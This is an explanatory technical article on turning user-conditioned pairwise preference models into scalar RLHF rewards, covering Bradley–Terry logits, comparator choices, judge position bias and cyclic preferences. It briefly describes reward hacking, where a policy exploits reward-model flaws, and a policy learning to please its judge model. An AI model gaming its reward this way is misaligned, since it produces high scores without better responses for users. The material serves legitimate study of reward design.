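# Turning a user-conditioned pairwise preference model into a scalar reward for RLHF: what is lost and which user is assumed

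## The preference model, the scalar reward and the two steps between them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's comparisons of their responses. It turns those comparisons into a reward, a single number for each response, and then trains the model to produce responses with higher rewards. People disagree about what makes a response good, so some newer systems predict comparisons for individual users. Given a prompt, two responses and some information about a user, they compute the probability that this user prefers the first response. That probability depends on the user and the second response, while the reward in ordinary RLHF depends on neither. Converting the probability into a reward therefore takes two separate operations, one to remove each dependence, and either can lose information.

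### Comparisons, reward, policy

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating written examples. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) counts this imitation as the first of three stages. In the second, developers fit a reward to human comparisons, and in the third they optimise the language model against that reward.

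The comparisons come from labellers, who see a prompt with two responses and pick one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that labellers are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced these ratings to a binary label before training the reward model. A strong preference and a slight one then get the same label, and can be distinguished only by how often labellers choose each response over many comparisons.

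The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and a response. In the last stage, the language model being trained, now called the policy, writes responses to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. No labeller takes part in this stage, so any information in the comparisons that the scores omit cannot reach the policy.

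### A preference model with a user among its inputs

A user-conditioned preference model returns P(y over y′ given x, u), the probability that user u prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the problem up this way in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They point out that the usual comparison data is enough, provided each comparison has a non-identifying label for the rater who made it.

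The user input u comes in several forms. The simplest is an identifier, which the model maps to a learned vector (an embedding). Li and colleagues build each known user's embedding from a part common to all users plus a personal offset. A user absent from training gets only the common part, so the model's output for that user is generic.

Another approach infers the vector from the user's past choices. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, describe an earlier method, Variational Preference Learning, which computes a latent vector from the responses a user has chosen and rejected. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses a similar method and divides each user's comparisons into a reference set, for working out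 what the user likes, and a target set, for learning the reward.

Nam and colleagues train a summariser to write a short text description of the user from past conversations. They score each summary by how well the reward model predicts that user's choices when given the summary. A user can read and correct such a summary, but not a vector.

How much the user input helps depends on how the two responses differ. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a preference model on 800 pairs of responses from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, with and without a coarse profile of the user (including age band, region, schooling and feedback habits). The profile raised overall accuracy from 76.9% to 81.9%. Accuracy rose from 62% to 76% on pairs where the choice depended on the style the user likes, and rose less where it depended on long-term preferences. The profile did not change accuracy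 on pairs where the better response reflected an understanding of the user's present situation or underlying need.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the logit

To get from comparisons to a reward, RLHF normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model. This is the assumption that every response has a score r, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

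P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns a reward gap of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a gap of 2 into about 0.88. Its inverse is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds, so under Bradley–Terry the logit of a choice probability equals the difference between the two rewards. To fit r, developers minimise −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over the labelled pairs. Lambert observes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The zero point of a reward is therefore arbitrary, and only differences between the rewards of responses are meaningful.

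The formula extends to individual users. Each user u has a reward r(x, y, u), and the difference between u's rewards for two responses to x is the logit of the probability that u chooses the first over the second.

A preference model that reads both responses together need not obey any of this, because it can return a probability for each pair without deriving it from separate scores. In practice, such models can be much more accurate. Hong and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise model from the same base model on the same preference data. Without user profiles, the Bradley–Terry model reached 59.5% accuracy and the pairwise model 76.9%. The gap overstates the benefit of reading the responses together, because the pairwise model also kept the language model's ability to generate its verdict as text, while the Bradley–Terry model used a classification layer. It is still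 a good reason to want the pairwise model, which must then be converted into a scalar reward.

### What the policy optimises

Raising the reward without limit would drag the policy far from ordinary language and towards whatever flaws the reward model has. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty:

expected reward − τ × KL(π, π_base).

Here π is the policy in training and π_base is the base policy, the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, draw responses from π, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under π than under π_base, and average. The KL weight τ sets the price of departing from the base policy, so a smaller τ means harder optimisation of the reward. (Papers disagree on notation. Li and colleagues write β for τ, while Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment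 From Social Choice Perspectives*, write β for 1/τ.)

This objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt,

π(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short proof. Call the distribution on the right π\*. Substituting it into the objective and rearranging gives

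expected reward − τ × KL(π, π_base) = τ ln Z − τ × KL(π, π\*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*.

The odds between two responses y and y′ under the trained policy are their odds under the base policy multiplied by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/τ). Suppose the base policy produces both equally often and the reward gap is 0.5. With τ = 1, the higher-reward response gets 62% of the probability that the two share, and with τ = 0.1 it gets 99.3%. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can become large in the policy.

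The formula describes the optimum when training can freely adjust the probability of every response. A real network trained for a finite number of steps only approximates this optimum, but the formula is still the best available guide to how a given reward shapes a policy. The preference data enter the formula only through r.

### Why convert at all

The most immediate reason to convert the model's preferences into a scalar reward is that the RLHF algorithms take one number per sampled response. The widely used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch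 between this need for scalars and models that are better suited to comparing responses.

Comparing every pair among K samples also takes a lot of computation. It requires K(K − 1)/2 calls to the preference model, a number that grows as K squared. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a language model of that name, comparing every pair among 16 responses to a prompt would take 120 calls. With 128 prompts in a batch, each training step would take 15,360 calls to a very large model that generates reasoning text before its verdict. NVIDIA instead arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with its neighbour, which takes 16 calls per prompt. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to make fewer calls, including a knockout tournament (on the order of K log K calls) and comparing every sample with a single reference response (on the order of K).

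The compute needed to compare all pairs of responses does not by itself rule out doing so, though. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. Its trainers still had to combine the results into one reward per response before the optimiser could use them.

The last reason is that the user may be unknown. A deployed policy may receive a prompt with no information about who sent it, in which case it draws from the same distribution of responses for everyone who sends that prompt. The training data may also lack this information. Nam and colleagues note that most real-world datasets have no user identifiers, partly for privacy. A preference model that requires information about the user would then be missing that input.

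### Two steps, in either order

Removing the second response and removing the user are different operations, and the possible stopping points form a square.

| | Compares two responses | Scores one response |
|---|---|---|
| **User among the inputs** | P(y over y′ given x, u) | r(x, y, u) |
| **No user among the inputs** | P(y over y′ given x) | r(x, y) |

The user-conditioned preference model sits at the top left and the scalar reward r(x, y) at the bottom right.

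Moving along the top row removes the second response and keeps the user. This loses nothing if each user's choices follow Bradley–Terry. We can set the reward of any one response to zero for every user, and the reward r(x, y, u) of any other response y is then the logit of the probability that user u prefers y to that response. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a reward of this type, which scores a single response given a latent vector for the user. Such a reward suits a policy that also takes the user as an input, like the personalised language model of Li and colleagues. With such a policy, there is no need to merge different people's preferences into one number.

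Moving down the left-hand column removes the user and keeps the comparison. The obvious way to do this is to average over users. If one user prefers y to y′ with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4, a user drawn at random from the two prefers it with probability 0.65. Barreto and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF uses this averaged probability, averaged over whichever raters supplied the data. A developer can also stop at pairwise preferences and never compute a scalar. Halpern and colleagues discuss a family of methods that do this, Nash learning from human feedback, which optimise a policy directly against the preferences.

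Many systems start with one of the two steps already done. NVIDIA's preference model compares two responses but has no user input, so its engineers only had to remove the second response. In standard reward modelling, developers do both steps at once by dropping the labels that identify raters and fitting a single Bradley–Terry score, r(x, y), to the remaining data. The score still represents the preferences of someone, real or constructed, who is the assumed user.

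The order of the steps can matter. A developer can average the users' probabilities and then fit scores to the averages, or score responses for each user and then average the scores. Because the logistic function is nonlinear, the two orders can produce different rewards from the same preference model.

### An example with two groups of users

To compute these differences in a small case, suppose someone asks how a heat pump works, and the policy can give a brief answer or a detailed one. Among the users who might send this prompt, 70% slightly prefer the brief answer and 30% strongly prefer the detailed one. Users within each group have the same rewards, and each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

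| Group | Share of users | Reward of brief minus reward of detailed | Probability of choosing brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers brief, slightly | 70% | +1 | 0.731 |
| Prefers detailed, strongly | 30% | −4 | 0.018 |

The last column is the logistic function of the column before it, so σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(−4) = 0.018. If asked to choose 100 times, a user from the larger group would pick the brief answer about 73 times, and a user from the smaller group about twice. "Slightly" and "strongly" refer only to these frequencies, because the only evidence of strength in comparison data is how consistently people choose.

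A preference model that takes the user as an input can reproduce both rows exactly, and so can a user-conditioned reward. A scalar reward has a single difference between the two answers, the same for every user. That difference depends on how the developer combines +1 and −4, or 0.731 and 0.018, and reasonable methods differ even in which answer they score higher.

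## Scoring one response with a model that compares two

For a given user and prompt, a user-conditioned preference model takes two responses, a and b, and predicts the probability that the user prefers a to b. We write ℓ(a, b) for the logit of this probability. A scalar reward can replace these logits without loss only if the logits of different pairs are consistent with one another.

### When an exact reward exists

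A reward r reproduces the preference model exactly if r(a) − r(b) = ℓ(a, b) for every pair. Such a reward exists when the logits meet two conditions for all responses a, b and c:

- Swapping the responses flips the sign: ℓ(b, a) = −ℓ(a, b).
- The logits add up: ℓ(a, c) = ℓ(a, b) + ℓ(b, c).

To construct the reward, we can choose any response c as the comparator and set r(y) = ℓ(y, c). Then r(a) − r(b) = ℓ(a, c) − ℓ(b, c). By the swap condition, this equals ℓ(a, c) + ℓ(c, b), which is ℓ(a, b) by additivity. Both conditions are also necessary, because differences between fixed numbers always satisfy them.

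Replacing the comparator c with d adds ℓ(c, d) to every reward. Two rewards that reproduce the same logits can differ only by a constant, which has no effect on training.

*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) states the same additivity condition for a general "preference margin". The paper obtains its margin by subtracting 1/2 from the probability, so its test differs from one on the logits. If a beats b and b beats c, each with probability 0.731, adding the logits (1 + 1 = 2) predicts that a beats c with probability 0.881, while adding the margins (0.231 + 0.231) predicts 0.962. A developer who wants a Bradley–Terry reward has to test whether the logits add.

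Additivity requires the logits for all 45 pairs of ten responses to follow from just nine reward differences. The usual training of a pairwise model doesn't enforce this.

A model can also violate additivity while ranking the responses consistently. Take a user from the group that slightly prefers the brief answer about heat pumps, and add a third answer that explains the device by analogy with a refrigerator. Drop the earlier assumption that this user's choices follow Bradley–Terry, and suppose the preference model returns these values:

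| Pair | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brief over detailed | 1 | 0.731 |
| Detailed over analogy | 2 | 0.881 |
| Brief over analogy | 1 | 0.731 |

The brief answer beats both others, and the detailed answer beats the analogy. If the logits were additive, the logit for brief over analogy would be 3, but the model returns 1. No scalar reward can match all three logits, so the result depends on how they are converted.

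### One fixed comparator

The simplest method uses one comparator c for each prompt and sets the reward to ℓ(y, c) or P(y over c). Scoring K samples takes K calls to the preference model, or 2K if the model judges each pair in both orders. When the logits satisfy both conditions, the logit reward is exact for any choice of c.

Otherwise the choice of comparator matters. If c is the detailed answer, the brief answer gets a reward of 1 and the detailed answer gets 0. If c is the analogy, the brief answer still gets 1 but the detailed answer gets 2, which reverses the model's own preference between them. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed comparator when training agents for open-ended tasks such as travel planning. They found that it measured how far each sample beat the comparator but missed subtle differences between samples.

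ByteDance's Pairwise-RL uses a fixed comparator and the probability version of the reward. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, trained a preference model to answer yes or no when asked whether one response is better than another. They reward a sampled response y by comparing it with a fixed response y\*:

r(y) = ½ [P(yes, y is better than y\*) + P(no, y\* is not better than y)].

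The two terms come from opposite presentation orders. Averaging them reduces the variance of the estimate and ensures that a response identical to y\* gets a reward of exactly 0.5.

Xu and colleagues use a model-written response, y\*, as the "ground truth". They sampled n responses from the model that reinforcement learning would start from and kept the one that an ordinary scalar reward model scored highest. Pairwise-RL therefore still relies on a scalar reward model to choose the response it compares others against.

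On an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using a scalar reward. Among public benchmarks, Pairwise-RL scored higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (55.1 versus 52.1), but lower on the coding test LiveCodeBench (45.9 versus 47.4). The two methods differed in both the reward model and the way its output became a reward, so these results do not show how much the conversion alone helped.

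A separate experiment on a smaller model varied only the comparator. The final score was 39.2 with a single random sample as y\*, 40.7 with the best of 5, 41.7 with the best of 30, and 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop at 50 to errors in the scalar model that picks the winner. Even the worst of 5 scored 40.1, higher than a single random sample. They explain this by saying that random samples vary in quality from prompt to prompt, so a win probability of 0.7 means something different on each prompt. Some of these differences are small, but they fit with the idea that a fixed-comparator reward depends on the comparator.

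### Why probabilities saturate

The probability version of the reward has a ceiling at 1 and a floor at 0. Near either end, a large change in the logit barely moves the probability. The slope of the logistic function is P(1 − P):

| Logit against the comparator | Probability of winning | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

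Raising the logit from 4 to 6 adds 2 to a logit reward but only about 0.016 to a probability reward. The gradient from a probability reward is therefore small when the policy already beats the comparator easily. It is also small when the policy nearly always loses, which is a reason not to choose a comparator far better than the policy.

Xu and colleagues consider saturation an advantage. Training focuses less on prompts where the policy already wins and more on prompts where the two responses are close. They argue that this limits reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to get high scores without producing better responses. But the reward also hardly distinguishes a good response from an excellent one, even if the user strongly prefers one of them.

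Their argument applies to PPO and only partly to GRPO, which divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose three samples have logits of 2, 4 and 6 against the comparator. Using the logits as rewards gives advantages (GRPO's normalised rewards) of −1.22, 0 and +1.22, while using the probabilities gives −1.40, +0.55 and +0.85. The division restores the overall size of the update, so GRPO does not give less weight to prompts that the policy already wins. Within the group, saturation still shrinks the gap between the two best samples from 1.22 to 0.30.

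The choice also changes the optimal policy. With a KL weight of 0.1, a logit reward multiplies the odds between the responses with logits of 6 and 4 by e^20, or about 485 million, while a probability reward multiplies them by 1.17. The same KL weight can therefore allow very different amounts of optimisation, so a developer who switches rewards has to tune it again.

Logits preserve differences that probabilities compress near 0 and 1, but they are hard to estimate there. An error of 0.001 in the probability moves the logit by about 0.4 near a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.004 near 0.5. To tell a logit of 6 from a logit of 8, a developer has to distinguish a response that loses about once in 400 comparisons from one that loses about once in 3,000. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) notes that the data needed to fit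 a Bradley–Terry reward can grow exponentially with the largest reward. If a judge returns only a winner, a single comparison provides no usable logit.

### Averaging over many comparators

Replacing the single comparator with a distribution q over responses gives the average win probability:

r(y) = average of P(y over c), with c drawn from q.

For example, q can be the base policy or a fixed collection of answers from another model. Sriraman and Block analyse this quantity, which they call the win-rate, for both kinds of q. They argue that it is often more meaningful than an expected reward, because developers usually observe comparisons and never the reward. The win-rate always lies between 0 and 1, so it could serve as a common scale across users.

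Scoring K samples by averaging over M comparators takes K × M calls, or twice as many if each pair is judged in both orders. With 8 samples and 16 comparators, one order takes 128 calls per prompt. If the judge returns only winners, the standard error of each average can be as high as 0.125 with 16 comparators, and reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 comparators.

Developers can draw the comparators once and reuse them. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang et al., 2026) does this to estimate how a response ranks among samples from a base model. The method ranks responses by a scalar score, so each response in the pool needs only one evaluation. With a pairwise model, a shared pool avoids generating new comparators, but every new response must still be compared with those in the pool.

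If the user's choices follow Bradley–Terry, the average win probability ranks responses correctly for any comparator distribution q, because a higher reward raises the probability of beating every comparator. The gaps between scores do depend on q. For example, if the comparators are weak, good responses all score close to 1.

Without Bradley–Terry, the ranking can depend on q as well. In the heat pump example, against an equal mix of the three answers, the brief answer has an average win probability of 0.65 and the detailed answer 0.55 (counting a comparison with an identical answer as 0.5). Against the analogy alone, the detailed answer has a win probability of 0.88 and the brief answer 0.73. The detailed answer ranks higher once analogies make up more than about 61% of the comparators.

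### Fitting scores to the model's outputs

Developers can also collect the preference model's outputs on many pairs and look for the scores that fit them best. A least-squares fit minimises the sum of

(ℓ(a, b) − [r(a) − r(b)])².

When the data include every pair among n responses, the solution is simple: r(a) is the average of ℓ(a, b) over all n responses, with ℓ(a, a) = 0. A Bradley–Terry fit minimises cross-entropy instead. Its scores reproduce each response's total win probability against the others, though not necessarily the probability for each pair. The two fits agree if the logits are additive. In the heat pump example they differ slightly from each other and more from the fixed-comparator rewards:

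| Conversion | Brief | Detailed | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit against the detailed answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| Logit against the analogy | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Average win probability, equal mix | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Least-squares fit to the logits | 0.67 | 0.33 | −1.00 |
| Bradley–Terry fit to the probabilities | 0.72 | 0.24 | −0.96 |

The least-squares fit is useful in practice because its errors measure how far the logits are from being additive. Here each fitted difference differs from its logit by 0.67, a third of the total discrepancy of 2.

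Fitting scores to all pairs of n responses takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the pairwise model for each prompt. A developer can make these calls in advance and train a network to predict the fitted scores. Reinforcement learning then needs one evaluation per response and no comparisons, which takes the least compute during training. However, the network has to score each response without seeing the alternative, and may lose the accuracy that made the pairwise model attractive.

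Xu and colleagues tried a least-squares version of this. They used the resulting scores to train PPO's value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished response will eventually get. Performance was worse than with a value model that could see the comparator, for example 36.8 against 39.5 on reasoning and 15.8 against 18.9 on coding. They attribute this to information lost in fitting separate scores. Their formula may also have contributed, because it fits a difference in scores to a probability. For two identical responses, the difference is 0 but the target is 0.5. Fitting the difference to the probability's logit would remove this mismatch.

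The kind of label used to fit the scores also matters. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of images with a known winner to train a scoring model. With a Bradley–Terry objective, the scores moved towards opposite ends of the scale, because widening the gap kept increasing the training reward even after the model had ranked the pair correctly. Fitting to a preference model's probabilities avoids this problem. If the target is 0.731, the cross-entropy for that pair is lowest at a score difference of 1 and rises again beyond it. Reducing the probability to a winner before the fit discards the size of the preference.

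### Comparing samples within a batch

The comparators can also come from the policy in training. Song and colleagues describe this as a common way to use pairwise judges in reinforcement learning. The policy writes K responses to a prompt, and the reward for each is its average probability of beating the others:

r(yᵢ) = (1/(K − 1)) × the sum of P(yᵢ over yⱼ) over all j ≠ i.

Comparing every pair among eight samples takes 28 calls, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. The method needs no reference answers, and the responses it compares against are always close to the policy's current ability.

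*Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses win rates of this kind to train image generators. It argues that scalar scores for similar images often differ by tiny amounts, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the standard deviation, whereas win rates spread across the whole range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues observed the same problem in scalar scores for agents. As the policy improved, its scores bunched together (between 0.8 and 0.9, for example), and the random variation in repeated scoring became comparable to the differences between samples.

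A wide spread alone does not make a reward informative. If the judge returns only winners and ranks eight samples consistently, their win rates are 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0, whether the samples differ greatly or hardly at all, so the benefit must come from more reliable comparisons.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, measured the gains on a benchmark of long research reports. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight samples per prompt, using a 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. They tested three methods: scoring each response separately, comparing all pairs, and running repeated knockout tournaments in which a response earns a point for each round it wins. The table gives the best result from several variants each of separate scoring and the tournament.

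| Reward | Score after first epoch | Score after second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, best variant | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, best variant | 52.28 | 55.09 |

All-pairs comparison had lost its early advantage by the end of the second epoch. Tournaments kept theirs, but results varied widely between settings. One variant scored 41.17 after the first epoch and 55.09 after the second, so picking the best of ten variants probably overstates how well the method works. The same 72-billion-parameter model supplied the training rewards and these evaluation scores, so the policy may have learned to produce what that particular model scores highly. Training took 88.6 hours with all-pairs comparison, against an average of 11.5 hours with separate scoring. The tournament that did best after the first epoch took 67.8 hours and used 21 calls per prompt.

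In-batch rewards cannot be used to track progress. The two win probabilities for each pair add up to 1, so the average reward in every group is 0.5 however good the responses are. Yang and colleagues therefore relied on outside evaluation to decide whether training was working.

The reward of a response also changes as the policy changes. Suppose a policy initially answers 80% of heat pump questions with an analogy. Most comparators are then analogies, and the detailed answer has a higher average reward than the brief one. Once training reduces analogies to below 61% of the comparators, the brief answer has the higher reward, even though the user and the preference model have stayed the same. This reversal cannot happen if the user's choices follow Bradley–Terry, because only the sizes of the rewards change. If the preferences are cyclic, the reversals may never end.

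The formula for the optimal policy assumes a fixed reward, so it does not directly describe this kind of training. Bai and colleagues chose to score each response separately in their reinforcement learning, partly because rewards based on a reference response or a sparse set of comparisons depend on which responses are used for comparison.

### When presentation order changes the choice

All four methods need a preference model that satisfies the swap condition. Language models used as judges often violate it, choosing a different response when the same two appear in the opposite order.

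Bai and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, did this on 54.7% of pairs in MMRB2, a benchmark of image comparisons. The rate was 44.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 25.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy was 51.3% in one order and 51.5% in the other, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Judges of text have similar problems. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports reversal rates from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers responses containing advertising, eight judges had an average error rate of 31.4% when the order changed. The rate also varies widely by task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 5.2% for Qwen3.8 27B on RewardBench and 26.3% on JudgeBench.

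Random variation explains only part of this. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) asked a Qwen3.5 model to compare edited images twice. Its choice changed on 10.5% of pairs when the question was identical and on 60.9% when the images swapped places. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on how often random variation alone could change a judge's choice. If a judge independently picks its favoured response with probability p each time, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Across the paper's four families of judges, the choice changed with the order on 55.4% of pairs, and for Gemma on 78.8%. A judge that ignored content and picked the first response 88% of the time would produce Gemma's rate.

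Averaging over the two orders, as Pairwise-RL does, always restores the swap condition, but how well it recovers the underlying preference depends on the bias. Suppose the true logit for a over b is d, and appearing first adds a constant β in a response's favor. The model's logit for a over b is then d + β when a is first and d − β when b is first, and the average of these logits is exactly d.

Averaging probabilities does not recover d. With d = 1 and β = 2, the two probabilities are 0.953 and 0.269. Their average is 0.611, whose logit is 0.45 instead of 1. With d = 2 and the same β, the logit is 1.05, more than twice 0.45, so the averaged probabilities can violate additivity even when the underlying preferences satisfy it. Averaging logits avoids this if the bonus is constant, but the logits can still be inconsistent if the bonus varies from pair to pair.

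If the judge returns only winners, averaging over both orders turns every pair whose winner changes with the order into a tie. Awuni and colleagues point out that this cancels a pure preference for the first position but also erases any real preference on those pairs. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* says that a related rule, keeping only pairs with the same winner in both orders, "filters rather than resolves" the instability.

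Averaging the two orders also doesn't make a weak judge accurate. If a judge picks a different response when the order is swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so that pair contributes 50% to average accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 51.4%, which implies that it was right on only about 53% of the pairs where its choice was stable. The same calculation gives about 71% for Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four text judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of stable pairs.

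Averaging both orders mainly improves the probabilities. For Qwen3.8 27B, *JEV-as-a-Judge* found that this left accuracy almost unchanged (89.3% before, 89.2% after) but improved the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the stated probabilities, from 0.158 to 0.136. Since a conversion to a scalar reward uses the probabilities, this improvement can justify doubling the number of calls even when the winners stay the same.

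*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that order effects are concentrated on close pairs. It compared language models with teachers who had judged which of two texts students would understand more easily. Judges with more order effects also gave more intransitive results across sets of three texts, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two rates. An apparent cycle in a model's outputs may therefore reflect inconsistent choices between similar responses rather than cyclic preferences in the user.

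## Cyclic preferences: what a single score cannot represent

A preference model can also return probabilities that fit no ranking at all. Suppose it predicts that a user prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. The best response then depends entirely on the comparator:

| Reward | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of beating A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C |
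| Probability of beating B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Probability of beating C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |
| Average over all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Three-way tie |

Each preference has a logit of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the logits around the loop add up to 2.54. For a scalar reward, the same sum is always zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

A larger network or more data cannot change this.

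The effect on the policy can be large. Suppose the base policy writes the three responses equally often, the comparator is A and the KL weight is 0.1. If the reward is the probability of beating A, the trained policy writes C 87% of the time, although the user prefers B to C. If the developer then makes C the comparator, training favours B, and making B the comparator in the next round favours A. Averaging over all three comparators stops this cycling, but it gives the responses equal rewards, so training leaves the policy unchanged.

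### Measuring the cyclic part

Most tables of comparisons lie between a perfect ranking and a pure cycle. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) showed how to split any such table into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. The method, HodgeRank, uses a result from geometry, the Hodge decomposition.

It treats each response as a point on a graph and each compared pair as an edge. Each edge has a signed number for the strength of the preference, such as the logit. The scores come from the same least-squares fit used earlier on the three heat pump answers. The fitted differences and the remainder are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of the original table.

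For those answers, the split is:

| Pair | Logit | Explained by scores | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief over detailed | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Detailed over analogy | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Analogy over brief | −1 | −1.67 | 0.67 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 4.67 | 1.33 |

The scores account for 78% of the sum of squares and the cyclic remainder for 22%, even though this user ranks the answers consistently. For the 0.7 cycle, the fitted scores are all zero, so the remainder is the whole table.

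Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also separate inconsistencies within triangles (the curl) from those that appear only around longer loops (the harmonic part). If most of the remainder is curl, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful, but the order of items ranked far apart can be trusted. In their example, a group of gourmets has no consistent order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, but almost all of them prefer caviar or truffles to any of the three. When the data include every pair, the harmonic part is zero, so checking the triangles is enough.

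The test works only if the comparisons form loops, and some methods that use few comparisons produce none. If a developer compares every response with one fixed response, the comparisons form a star. Scores then fit the data perfectly, so the remainder is zero even if the user's preferences are cyclic. NVIDIA's arrangement of 16 responses in a circle contains a single loop, so it provides one check on the whole group.

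Missing pairs can also produce confident mistakes. In the 0.7 cycle, suppose labellers compare A with B and B with C but never C with A. A Bradley–Terry reward fits those two pairs exactly and predicts that A beats C with probability 0.845, when the true probability is 0.3.

### One inconsistent person or several consistent ones

One person can have cyclic preferences after weighing several features. Colaço Carr and colleagues take an example from a 1954 paper by Kenneth May, in which a person picks whichever option is better on two features out of three. Suppose a user judges the heat pump answers this way:

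| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brief | Detailed | Analogy |
| Completeness | Detailed | Analogy | Brief |
| Ease of reading | Analogy | Brief | Detailed |

The brief answer is more accurate and easier to read than the detailed one. The detailed answer is more accurate and more complete than the analogy, and the analogy is more complete and easier to read than the brief answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related cause, in which different attributes dominate different comparisons. For example, a user might choose by length when one answer is much longer and by accuracy otherwise.

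*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for multi-feature cycles in benchmark results by treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which language model was better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Because the search covered every set of three measures drawn from six, the result shows that such cycles are easy to find but does not estimate how often they occur.

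The other source of cycles appears when three users replace the three features in the table. One user ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. Each user is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, because two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Keeping the user identifier removes a cycle of this second type. Suppose each user's choices follow Bradley–Terry, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for their first-, second- and third-ranked responses. The probability that a random user prefers A to B is then 0.593, and the same holds for B over C and C over A. Averaging the probabilities has therefore created a cycle that no user has, and the logits of these averages sum to 1.13 around the loop. For each user separately, the logits sum to zero, so a developer can find rewards that fit that user exactly.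 Averaging those rewards across users gives zero for all three responses, which is a tie. Whether different users' rewards can meaningfully be averaged is a separate problem.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar three-person example and concludes that the Bradley–Terry assumption requires preferences from a single individual. Even a single individual's preferences can violate the assumption if they are inconsistent. For the user who weighs three features, the logits do not sum to zero even though the model is given the user's identifier.

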